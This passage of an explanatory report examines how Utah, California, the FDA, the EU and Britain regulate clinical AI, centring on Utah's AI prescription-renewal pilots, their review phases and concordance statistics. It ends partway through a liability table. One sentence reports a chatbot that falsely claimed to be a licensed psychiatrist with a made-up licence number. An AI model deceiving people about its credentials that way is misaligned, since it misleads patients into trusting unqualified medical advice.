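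Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes. If the pictures are clear enough, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. No specialist has to read the photographs. The trial behind the decision enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. In July 2026 Medicare proposed a new payment track for clinical software that would include retinal imaging AI, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

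Retinal screening was an easy place to start. The software is used to answer one question from one kind of image. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary specialist visit, and a missed case usually delays treatment of a slow disease. The researchers could also check the software's results because specialist graders examined more detailed images of the same eyes.

Prescription renewals can't be checked against a comparable set of correct answers. Whether a patient should stay on blood-pressure tablets depends on symptoms, kidney function, other medicines and current blood pressure, and the doctor who renews them may never learn whether that was the right decision. Utah nevertheless chose renewals for its first test of AI that prescribes.

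### How Utah suspends its own rules

Utah runs a regulatory sandbox, in which the state temporarily suspends specific rules for one company under set conditions. The legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to manage it. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the industry must also approve any agreement. For prescribing, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

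The first agreement on prescribing was with Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors. Although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026. The Division promises not to take action against Doctronic for letting software authorise prescription renewals, as long as the company keeps to the terms. Patients keep their right to sue. The agreement lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and the Office can end it at any time.

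A patient proves his identity and photographs his pill bottle or its label. The software reads the drug and dose, then searches Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network, for a newer prescription. If the dose has changed, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the software asks why he takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests he should have had. It then applies clinical guidelines and either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician. Pharmacists can see that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician, and the patient can ask for a human at any point.

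The software may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Its list of about 190 drugs includes the common blood-pressure tablets amlodipine and lisinopril, so the dizzy man from the refill example could use it. If he mentions his dizziness in response to the side-effect questions, the software should escalate his case. If he has stopped noticing the dizziness or blames it on poor sleep, nothing else in the process is likely to reveal it. A commentator in Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, but the AI can't.

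### Five pilots and their phases

Utah has since approved four more pilots. Legion Health's chatbot renews some psychiatric prescriptions under an agreement signed in mid-March 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. In October the state announced agreements with August AI, Nolla Health and Expect Fitness.

All five start with review before the AI acts. The published terms for Doctronic, Legion and Nolla also describe two later stages, in which physicians review every case afterward and then only a sample.

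| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may authorise | Renewals of about 190 common drugs | Renewals of non-controlled psychiatric maintenance drugs | First and repeat prescriptions of acne drugs applied to the skin |
| Review before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | Every case, by two physicians |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | All cases in the second phase |
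| Final phase | 5–10% of renewals each month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% of cases |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure given | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed "hard stop" |

A hard stop is a finding that should always send the patient to a human. In Legion's pilot, hard stops include suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects and pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Legion's software may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. Doctronic's agreement lists how well the software agrees with physicians as one of its benchmarks but sets no minimum figure, so the decision to advance rests largely on the Office's judgement.

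Nolla's AI has the widest authority of the three because it can start a treatment. It grades acne from photographs of the face taken at five angles, then chooses from a short list of drugs. But starting a drug is not always riskier than continuing one. An unsuitable acne cream will usually do less harm than an unsuitable renewal of a blood thinner, which makes Nolla's lower threshold easier to defend.

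August AI's software, like Doctronic's, renews prescriptions for maintenance drugs, but only for adults in stable health, and it also screens them for suicidal thoughts. Utah applied some lessons from Doctronic's pilot. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* lists these as outside evaluators, a better connection to medical records and a formula for judging which drugs are too risky to include.

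Expect Fitness uses a questionnaire to assign diagnosis codes to women with pelvic-floor problems, such as incontinence or pain after childbirth, and drafts home exercise plans based on those codes. Physical therapists review the plans in the first phase. If the questionnaire leads to the wrong diagnosis, the exercises may be wrong for the patient even though they match the code, so the reviewer needs to check the diagnosis as well as the plan.

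### Doctronic's first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises the results the state published in May from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate. The AI did not recommend renewal in the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 69% of these decisions and called 31% overly cautious.

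Out of 100 requests, the AI would recommend 72 renewals. The first physician would approve about 66 of them, the second would approve about four more, and about two would remain in doubt. Of the other 28 requests, physicians would have renewed about nine.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each case using the information the AI had gathered. The state has started an independent review. A second physician looked at cases in which the first had hesitated, but apparently not at those the first had approved, so this step could only raise the agreement figure. The 91% figure is therefore more useful. It would not meet the threshold for either Legion or Nolla, though a request for more information is a mild form of disagreement and the other pilots may count it differently.

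Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more of the cases where physicians thought it was too cautious. This would spare some patients a delay, but looser rules could also lead the AI to approve cases that it now rightly escalates. Doctronic would do better to wait for the independent review before changing the rules.

About three months into the pilot, the state said in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had sent the state its own analyses of cases in which its software and physicians disagreed, and it rated no case above "minor-to-moderate risk". But outside testers found potential weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit.

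The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. Either fewer than 250 patients had used it or the state wanted more evidence before starting the second phase. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the signed agreement calls for retrospective review of every case. The original term ended in late October 2026 unless the Office extended it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and Nolla starts the 12-month term only when the service opens, so Nolla won't lose time before its launch as Doctronic did.

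All the results published so far therefore come from arrangement (c), in which a doctor authorises the decision. They help show whether the software is ready for arrangement (d), but they don't show what happens when the software acts first.

### The licensing board's objections

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They said they had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They also argued that every refill requires a new clinical assessment, because the patient may have developed side effects or started an interacting drug, or may need a different dose. Patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

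At a meeting in March, several members of Utah's medical board said the state's AI prescription pilot was practising medicine without a licence. The board's chair, Alan Smith, feared that "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the Office and the Division said that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. KUER notes that the officials did not disclose the experts' overall conclusions. The state and the board have since formed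 a joint working group.

The reply is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but the board's clinical objection applies mainly to the later phases. Once physicians review cases only after the AI has acted, a patient can take an unsuitable drug for days before a physician opens the case. In the final phase, most cases will get no physician review.

The board's standard is also higher than much of current practice. A covering doctor often renews prescriptions from a long queue without looking closely at recent tests. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026) adds that many patients struggle to reach or pay for a doctor, and that many long-term prescriptions change little. She argues that the pilot deserves careful analysis, not dismissal. But opposition has continued, and on 30 July Public Citizen (2026) published a letter in which 11 organisations urged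 the Federation of State Medical Boards to press state boards to oppose AI renewals until further review.

### Should the AI have to see the patient's records?

Critics also objected that Doctronic doesn't need the patient's medical record. Surescripts can show that a patient has collected his tablets, but it won't reliably show that his kidney function has fallen, that his last blood pressure reading was low, or that a specialist told him to stop the drug.

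The state answered this on 6 May in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It considered three options:

- require Doctronic to obtain the record or hold a free telehealth visit before the AI renews anything;
- recommend one or the other to patients, and record the reason if they decline;
- leave the pilot as it was.

The Office recommended the second, arguing mainly that other ways of renewing a prescription also work without full records. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and a Utah pharmacist may give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own files. A strict requirement would also shut out some of the people the pilot is meant to help. By one estimate the Office cites, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

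The Office concedes that the comparison has limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a pharmacist may know him. Doctronic's AI handles long-term treatment, where old test results matter most. An emergency refill covers a short gap until the patient reaches his doctor, but repeated AI renewals could put off that visit. The agreement does limit how many renewals a patient can have without seeing a doctor.

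The Office's other argument is weaker. It describes the drug list as excluding medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, and concludes that full records would add only modest safety. But the same memorandum gives metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, as an example of a drug for which kidney tests are relevant. It also proposes new safeguards for several other drugs on the list:

- Doctronic should no longer renew flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.
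- Patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel should answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a physician at about 90 days, and have current test results on file.
- The AI should not renew short courses of steroids, and patients on long-term prednisone should see a physician at 60 days and then every quarter.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, should have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and see a physician at 90 days.

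These are sensible proposals, and they show that the original list included drugs for which recent results matter. A requirement limited to specific drugs may be the best compromise. A patient renewing an allergy tablet would not need a record, but a patient on a blood thinner would need a recent kidney test or an appointment.

### What the phases can detect

Each phase either ends after a fixed number of cases or continues with a fixed share of them. Those numbers determine which dangers reviewers have a realistic chance of seeing.

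Suppose the true rate of serious harm is *p*. If patients' outcomes are independent, the chance of seeing no serious harm in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%, and for large *n* it is close to

*p* = 3 / *n*

The 3% figure for the 100 supervised conversations in Boston comes from this calculation. With no serious event in Doctronic's first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, and with none in 1,000 it could be as high as 0.3%. At 0.3%, a service that renewed 10,000 prescriptions a month would seriously harm about 30 people a month. The calculation also assumes that someone notices every serious event. If Doctronic heard about only half of them, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6% even with none reported in 1,000 patients.

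A reviewer may spot a dangerous decision before it harms anyone, so reviewing decisions can reveal a problem sooner than tracking injuries. But dangerous decisions may also be rare. The table shows how likely they are to come up for review if the AI makes one dangerous decision per 1,000 cases.

| Cases reviewed | Highest rate of serious events compatible with seeing none | Chance that the cases include a dangerous decision |
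|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 6% | 5% |
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |

The last phase is the least likely to reveal a dangerous renewal in any given month. If Doctronic renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and its physicians read 5% of them, they would review 50. Roughly one renewal a month would be dangerous, and the chance of it being in their sample would be about 5%. Over a full year, the chance of drawing at least one would be about 45%, or about 70% with a 10% sample. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises the danger when she sees it. If she caught only a third of errors, as the doctors did in the study of replies to patients, her chance of finding a dangerous renewal in any month with a 5% sample would fall below 2%.

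Sampling is better at detecting common problems. Suppose physicians normally disagree with 3% of renewals, and a new version of the model raises this to 10%. If the clinic reviewed 50 cases a month and investigated whenever physicians disagreed with five or more, it would have a false alarm in about 2% of normal months and catch the change in about 57% of months after the update. A monthly sample is worth keeping, but it can't replace full review of renewals for the drugs most likely to cause serious harm.

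Agreement rates are uncertain too. If a physician agrees with the AI in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 89% and 98%. Legion's first threshold of over 98% allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. Software with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass about one time in eight by luck. A clinic could reduce this risk by requiring the lower end of the plausible range to meet the threshold, though it would then need to review more cases.

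### Why agreement is not the same as being right

The pilots rely on concordance because it is easy to measure. But a physician and an AI can agree and both be wrong, especially when they work from the same information. Suppose the dizzy man tells the software that he feels fine. The physician reads an interview that reports no side effects and approves the renewal. This counts as agreement, but nothing in the interview shows that the man's blood pressure drops when he stands up.

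Concordance also depends on how carefully the physician reads. Imagine 1,000 renewals that the AI recommends, 20 of which are mistakes that the physician could identify from the file. Three reviewers would produce these results:

| Reviewer | Mistakes caught | Correct renewals she questions | Concordance | Mistakes that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 20 |
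| Catches about a third | 7 | 20 | 97.3% | 13 |
| Catches 90% | 18 | 20 | 96.2% | 2 |

This software would pass a 98% threshold only with the reviewer who approves everything. A company that wants to reach the next phase therefore has a reason to prefer lenient reviewers, even if nobody consciously chooses them. Independent reviewers would remove the financial interest, but they could still have automation bias. A stronger test would have the physician decide from the interview before seeing the AI's recommendation, and would include planted errors to measure how many she catches.

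Disagreement doesn't prove an error either. Two careful doctors can differ on whether a patient should have a blood test before another 90 days of tablets. To learn who was right, someone has to find out what happened to the patient, as the retinal researchers did when they compared the software's answers with better images of the eye.

Utah plans to collect some of this information. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) lists outcomes the pilot tracks, including safety, costs, and whether patients keep taking their medicines. But the Office has scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases, so the state could end prior review before it knows whether AI renewals benefit patients.

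The state could gather some of that evidence earlier, while physicians still approve every renewal. It could ask a few hundred patients on blood-pressure drugs to have their pressure measured at the pharmacy and answer questions from a nurse who hasn't read the AI's interview. The check would show how often the AI had missed low blood pressure or a side effect, including in cases where the AI and the physician had agreed.

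## What do regulators and statutes require?

In the United States, AI in patient care is subject to both federal device law and state licensing law. Under device law, a company may need the FDA's authorisation before it sells software to diagnose or treat disease. State licensing law reserves work such as diagnosing and prescribing for people with a licence. A company can comply with one and still break the other. UpDoc's insulin app has FDA clearance, whereas Doctronic can run its pilot because Utah promised not to enforce some of its licensing rules.

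A state's promise not to enforce certain laws can cover several professions. Holland & Knight reports that Utah agreed not to enforce its telehealth act or parts of its pharmacy, medical and physical therapy practice acts for Expect Fitness's exercise plans. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work* explains that the rules on medical practice assume a licensed human does the work. The Office thinks most of these rules still fit, but providers can't always tell which ones do.

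According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), only a natural person with a licence may practise medicine in California, so AI may not diagnose or treat a patient. But a physician may use AI as a tool, and does not have to see the patient in person or in real time if remote care meets the standard of care. Arrangement (c), in which the AI interviews the patient and a doctor later authorises the advice, may therefore be lawful, though the doctor must also conduct an appropriate examination before prescribing.

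States have begun to use licensing law against consumer chatbots too. Pennsylvania took action against Character.AI after a chatbot claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up licence number, according to Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*. The false claim makes that an easy case, but a chatbot that tells a patient which tablet to stop without ever claiming to be a doctor is harder to classify.

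### When software for clinicians escapes device law

Congress exempted some software for clinicians from device law in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart tracing;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline;
- it supports a health professional or gives her recommendations;
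- it lets her review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that she need not rely primarily on them.

In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA keeps these conditions but interprets them less strictly. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

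The doctor in the refill example might ask an LLM what could explain her patient's dizziness. The tool may be exempt if it shows the studies and guidelines behind its answer, but it fails the third condition if it gives that same answer to the patient. Failing the condition does not automatically make it a device, because device status depends on the maker's intended use. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT Health as not intended for diagnosis or treatment therefore matters.

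The fourth condition is hard to apply to LLMs. A doctor can open a cited guideline and check whether it supports the answer, but she can't check how the model chose that guideline or what it left out. The condition also depends on what she can review, whether or not she does. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study could check the drafts against the patients' messages but still missed most of the faulty ones. A tool could therefore meet the condition even if doctors often missed its errors.

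### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which includes LLMs. The paper has no legal force. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy could be months or years away. After a similar paper on AI in 2019, the FDA took several years to issue its main guidance.

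The paper would rate the risk of each function on two axes. The first is the activity, which ranges from giving information to acting without a human. The second is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Software that renews prescriptions for an allergy tablet and software that renews them for a blood thinner would rate the same on activity, but the blood thinner software would rate much higher on harm.

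Software functions for patients may need stricter controls than those for clinicians because patients are less able to recognise errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The FDA is considering a pre-release test of competency "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed", as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. According to the FDA's announcement, the maker would first test the software on benchmarks without patients, then confirm in a clinical setting that it performs as intended.

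This resembles Bergman's proposal to license AI through exams and supervised practice, and the exam is again the weaker part. In the Oxford study, models that did well alone did far worse when ordinary people used them. A clinical test of a patient-facing product would therefore need to include ordinary patients as well as cases that a doctor has written up.

The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if the maker monitored the product closely afterwards. Monitoring can find harms too rare to appear in a trial, but patients bear the risk in the meantime. The FDA also may not have the power to enforce such commitments. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* suggests that the ideas for evaluation before release fit existing procedures, but that those for control after release may require new legal authority. If the agency relaxed evaluation before it had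 that authority, patients would get less protection at both stages.

Many products run on a model that another company built and can change. The FDA would still require the device maker to evaluate the finished device. The FDA asked how device makers could detect and respond to changes in the underlying model, for example through contracts or technical controls. Model developers could also voluntarily file information about their models with the FDA, which device makers could refer to in their applications.

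Comments closed on 19 October. Covington's lawyers had already pointed out that the paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions count as devices, how much evidence each level of risk requires, or how the two axes relate to the three risk classes that device law already uses. The first question matters most for arrangement (e), because none of the scheme would apply to a product that isn't a device.

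Sources disagree on whether any device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. MedTech Dive reports that none does, while UpDoc says its cleared app uses an LLM.

### Devices that reach patients before authorisation

The FDA has a pilot under which it may choose not to enforce its authorisation requirement for some digital devices, so that they can reach patients while their makers collect and report data on how those patients fare. It announced the pilot, called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), in December 2025 and linked it to a new Medicare payment model for chronic conditions. The agency planned to select up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas, including behavioural health.

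TEMPO works much like Utah's sandbox, but it covers digital health devices with or without AI. It does not change state licensing law, so software that prescribed drugs under TEMPO would still need a state's permission.

### How California's bill changed

California's Assembly Bill 1979, which Assemblymember Mia Bonta introduced and the California Nurses Association sponsored, began as a near-ban on AI in clinical work. The signed version mainly requires hospitals and clinics to protect clinicians' judgement. CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the signed text and summaries of the earlier versions.

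| Version | Main duty |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Not to use AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgement |
| 9 April | Not to use AI to replace that judgement |
| Committee rewrite, 21 April | To ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on AI output, and that a professional exercises independent judgement when she reviews and approves it |
| By 2 July | To take reasonable steps so that she "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgement, and not to let AI independently perform licensed functions |
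| Signed 30 September | The same duties, with a narrower definition of the AI tools that inform care |

Physicians' groups, hospitals, health plans and technology companies opposed the April version. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026) quotes the California Medical Association's objection that the bill would effectively prohibit AI in patient assessment, care coordination and clinical notes, even under a physician's direct supervision. That was a fair reading of "replace the use of professional judgment", because a tool that summarises a chart replaces some of the judgement a doctor would have used to read it.

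In the summer, Epic, which sells medical record software, still opposed the bill, and Kaiser Permanente and the California Hospital Association opposed it unless it was changed. These opponents considered its definition of AI too broad, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026). The medical association and the hospital association both ended up neutral, according to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*.

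Nurses supported the bill because they feared that hospitals would use AI to replace them. Michelle Gutierrez Vo, a president of the nurses' association, said employers were already using AI to do work that belongs to nurses and doctors. Another union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers, filed a complaint in July saying that a Kaiser algorithm, without a licensed clinician's oversight, recommended a level of care to people seeking mental health treatment. Kaiser replied that its clinicians make the decisions, not its technology. But neither Bonta's office nor the nurses' association could name a current use of AI that the law would prohibit.

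### What the signed text requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to hospitals and other health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices. Apart from the duty to protect independent judgement, they may not use AI to do either of two things:

- independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves to licensed professionals;
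- direct or instruct unlicensed staff in performing such a function.

Under the first duty in the signed text, the clinic need only take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider *retains the ability* to exercise independent judgement. The text does not require her to review each output. Press and legal summaries make this duty sound stronger than it is. KALW reported that a doctor or nurse would need to have the final say. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes a duty to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent judgement.

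The ban on independent performance is stricter, but the law does not define "independently". A clinic that let Doctronic's software renew prescriptions and checked only a sample afterwards would almost certainly break the ban. The case of UpDoc's app is less clear because it changes insulin doses without first getting approval, but within a plan that a clinician has written for the patient. A clinic could argue that the clinician is still making the decision.

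Retinal screening software such as IDx-DR works without such a plan. The FDA authorised it to determine by itself whether a patient has diabetic eye disease, but the ban has no exception for FDA-authorised devices. If reading the photographs counts as a licensed function, a California clinic may be unable to use the software as the FDA intended. Legislators probably didn't mean to prohibit a screening test that had been on the market for eight years, but the licensing boards or a court may have to confirm this.

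Enforcement depends mainly on the state's medical boards, which can discipline a physician who violates the law and can seek an injunction where a violation amounts to practising without a licence. Earlier versions of the bill would also have extended the criminal penalties that apply to health facilities. The Medical Board still expected that it could face major costs if it had to litigate.

The law does little about what chatbots tell patients at home. California treats a company that offers consumers a health care chatbot as a provider, but only under its medical privacy rules. If the dizzy man uploads his kidney tests to such a chatbot, the law limits what the company may do with them but not what the chatbot may advise.

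On the same day, Newsom vetoed SB 903, which would have restricted AI in psychotherapy, and AB 2575, which would have protected health workers from retaliation for following or rejecting an AI's output. He criticised AB 2575 for its "solely based on" standard of evidence, and doubted that the state's labour commissioner had the medical expertise to judge such disputes. Without that protection, a doctor who reads each draft properly may find it harder to resist a manager who wants her to hurry.

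### Utah's draft: what counts as review

Utah is considering a more exact approach. On 24 November 2026 its AI policy office and Representative Dave Shallenberger published draft language for the 2027 legislative session. The office calls the draft "not set in stone" and has asked for comments. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes its three classes of clinical AI:

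| Class | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Assistive | Helps a provider, for example with notes or possible diagnoses, but leaves every clinical action to her "affirmative decision" |
| Directive | Carries out a clinical action before a provider reviews it, under an approved written protocol |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review |

Directive and integrated autonomous systems could operate only under an agreement with the state, like the one that covers Doctronic. No such agreement could waive malpractice liability.

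The draft defines meaningful review in much the same way as prior review. A licensed provider must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and must have the authority to change or reject it. Five practices do not count:

- reading only a sample of what the AI produces;
- reading an output once the patient already has it;
- making sure only that the software worked or that someone filled in every field;
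- sending outputs automatically unless a clinician intervenes;
- relying on a clinician who has too many outputs to check, or who lacks the time or information to judge each one.

The first two exclusions cover the later phases of Utah's prescribing pilots. The fourth covers the live supervision in the Boston study of AMIE, which is more surprising. Each reply reached the patient unless the physician intervened, so her supervision wouldn't count, even though it took more of her time than reading a message would. The definition is reasonable for a prescription, which a doctor can approve in advance, but it fits a live conversation badly because the doctor would have to approve every sentence. g-AMIE comes closer to meeting it because a doctor approves the diagnosis and the plan, but the AI's questions still reach the patient before a doctor sees them.

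Hospitals would also have to keep written answers to six questions about each AI tool:

- which version they run;
- which class it belongs to;
- which patients they use it on;
- who may act on its output, and when a clinician must review or overrule it;
- whom they tell when it fails;
- who answers for it legally.

Hospitals could not make using the tool a condition of employment. This would protect a doctor who refuses to use a drafting tool, but perhaps not one who uses it more slowly than her employer wants. The state would enforce these duties through the hospital's licence.

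A hospital needs information from the vendor to answer such questions well, but federal law will soon require less disclosure. From 28 December 2026, certified medical record systems will no longer have to include information on how a predictive tool was built or how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic. Utah's draft would instead have hospitals obtain this information before they use a tool. California's SB 503, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to give clinics documentation on training data, performance, bias and foreseeable risks. It also requires clinics to monitor the tool's effects on patients.

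### Two hundred drafts an hour

If a doctor approves 200 AI-drafted replies to patients an hour, she has 18 seconds for each. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, she can read 72 words in that time. If a patient's message and the draft reply total 160 words, reading both once takes 40 seconds. At that rate, she could read only 90 an hour, even without opening a chart or changing a word.

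Under California's law, the clinic could plausibly argue that the clinician retains the ability to exercise independent judgement because she can edit or reject any draft. It could also argue that the AI doesn't act independently because she approves every message. The licensing board could reply that she can't judge a message she has no time to read, and that the clinic failed to take reasonable steps. Either side might win, because the law doesn't define the ability to exercise judgement or mention workload.

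The committee's April wording would have made the board's case much easier. It required professionals to exercise independent judgement when approving a decision, and barred decisions based solely on the AI's output. A doctor who clicks "send" after 18 seconds has hardly done more than accept the output. The amendments that won over the medical and hospital associations also weakened the law for such hasty approvals, where patients may most need its protection.

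An older California law gives the clinic another reason to call this a review. Since 2025, clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters have had to include a notice that AI wrote the message, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. If the clinic counts her click as review, it can leave out the notice, and the patient isn't told that software wrote the reply about his dizziness or that a doctor barely looked at it.

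Under Utah's draft, this doctor's approval isn't meaningful review, because she has too many outputs and too little time. It is less clear how the software would be classified. It seems to be assistive, because she makes an affirmative decision on each of the software's drafts. But if one of them renews a prescription or changes a treatment, the software also seems to be integrated autonomous, because it does so without meaningful review. The same product could then be assistive in a clinic that sends 20 drafts an hour but need a state agreement in one that sends 200. Legislators could close this gap by requiring meaningful review for assistive systems that affect treatment.

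The draft also gives no number for "too many". A fixed limit would be easy to enforce but crude, because a reply about test results takes longer to check than one about a flu shot. Without a limit, the clinic and the state could disagree about whether 60 replies an hour is acceptable. Planting errors in the replies would help settle this by measuring how many a doctor catches at a given speed.

| Arrangement | California's AB 1979 | Utah's draft |
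|---|---|---|
| A doctor reads each draft with the chart open | Allowed | Meaningful review |
| A doctor approves 200 drafts an hour | Unclear | Not meaningful review |
| A doctor watches a live AI conversation and can stop it | Unclear if the AI suggests diagnoses | Not meaningful review |
| AI renews prescriptions and a doctor audits a sample | Almost certainly barred | Only under a state agreement |

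The clinic could reduce the doctor's load by sorting the messages first. If 150 of the 200 concern parking, opening hours or directions, no doctor needs to see them, and California's law exempts automated communication that involves no professional judgement. The doctor would then have 72 seconds for each of the other 50, enough to read the 160 words and glance at the chart but not to investigate a new symptom. The sorting must also be reliable, because a message about parking may also mention dizziness.

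Neither state has found a way to keep prior review from taking up much of clinicians' time. Opponents of SB 903 complained that it would burden therapists with constant sign-off on routine AI activity, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*. The same complaint applies to Utah's definition. Spending two minutes on each of the 200 messages would take a doctor almost seven hours, compared with one hour now. The definition would make it harder to pass off hurried approval as review, but a clinic without more staff would have to send fewer AI drafts or seek a state agreement.

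### The European Union and Britain

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on both makers and hospitals. It treats AI medical devices as high-risk if an outside body must assess their safety. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

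The Act doesn't generally require a clinician to approve each output. A doctor who watches a live conversation and can stop it would more easily satisfy Article 14 than Utah's definition of meaningful review. The Act also sets no limit on workload, but if the drafting tool were high-risk, the doctor with 200 drafts an hour would be a problem for the hospital, because she could hardly oversee the tool effectively at that speed.

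These duties do not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved their start dates from August 2026 and August 2027 to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The December 2027 date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage of patients, and the August 2028 date is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed that the high-risk requirements should no longer apply directly to medical devices.

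Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. In 2023 the agency said that a general-purpose LLM is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but one that a company adapts or markets for medical use probably is. The dizzy man could therefore get the same advice from two chatbots, only one of which the agency regulates. The MHRA runs a sandbox called AI Airlock, where companies and regulators test how the current rules apply to new products. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules.

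## Who answers for harm?

Device and licensing rules control what a company may sell and who may practise medicine, but they don't compensate an injured patient. The patient usually has to sue under state law and prove the case against each defendant separately. The clinician, the clinic and the developer can each blame the others, and how well that defence works depends largely on who looked at the AI's output before it took effect.

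Suppose the man from the refill example takes amlodipine for his blood pressure, and an urgent care clinic has just given him the antibiotic clarithromycin for a chest infection. Clarithromycin slows the breakdown of amlodipine in the body, so his blood pressure can fall too low. His own clinic renews the amlodipine anyway. Two days later he faints and breaks his hip. He has four main claims:

| Claim | What he must prove | Where proof often fails |
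|---|---|---|
| Malpractice, against the doctor | She owed him care, fell below the standard of care, and so caused the injury | He needs an expert to say what a competent doctor would have done |
| Liability for an employee, against the clinic | The doctor's malpractice, and that she was working for the clinic | She may be an independent contractor |
| The clinic's own negligence | It chose, tested, staffed or monitored the AI carelessly, and this caused the injury | The evidence is inside the clinic, and few accepted standards exist |
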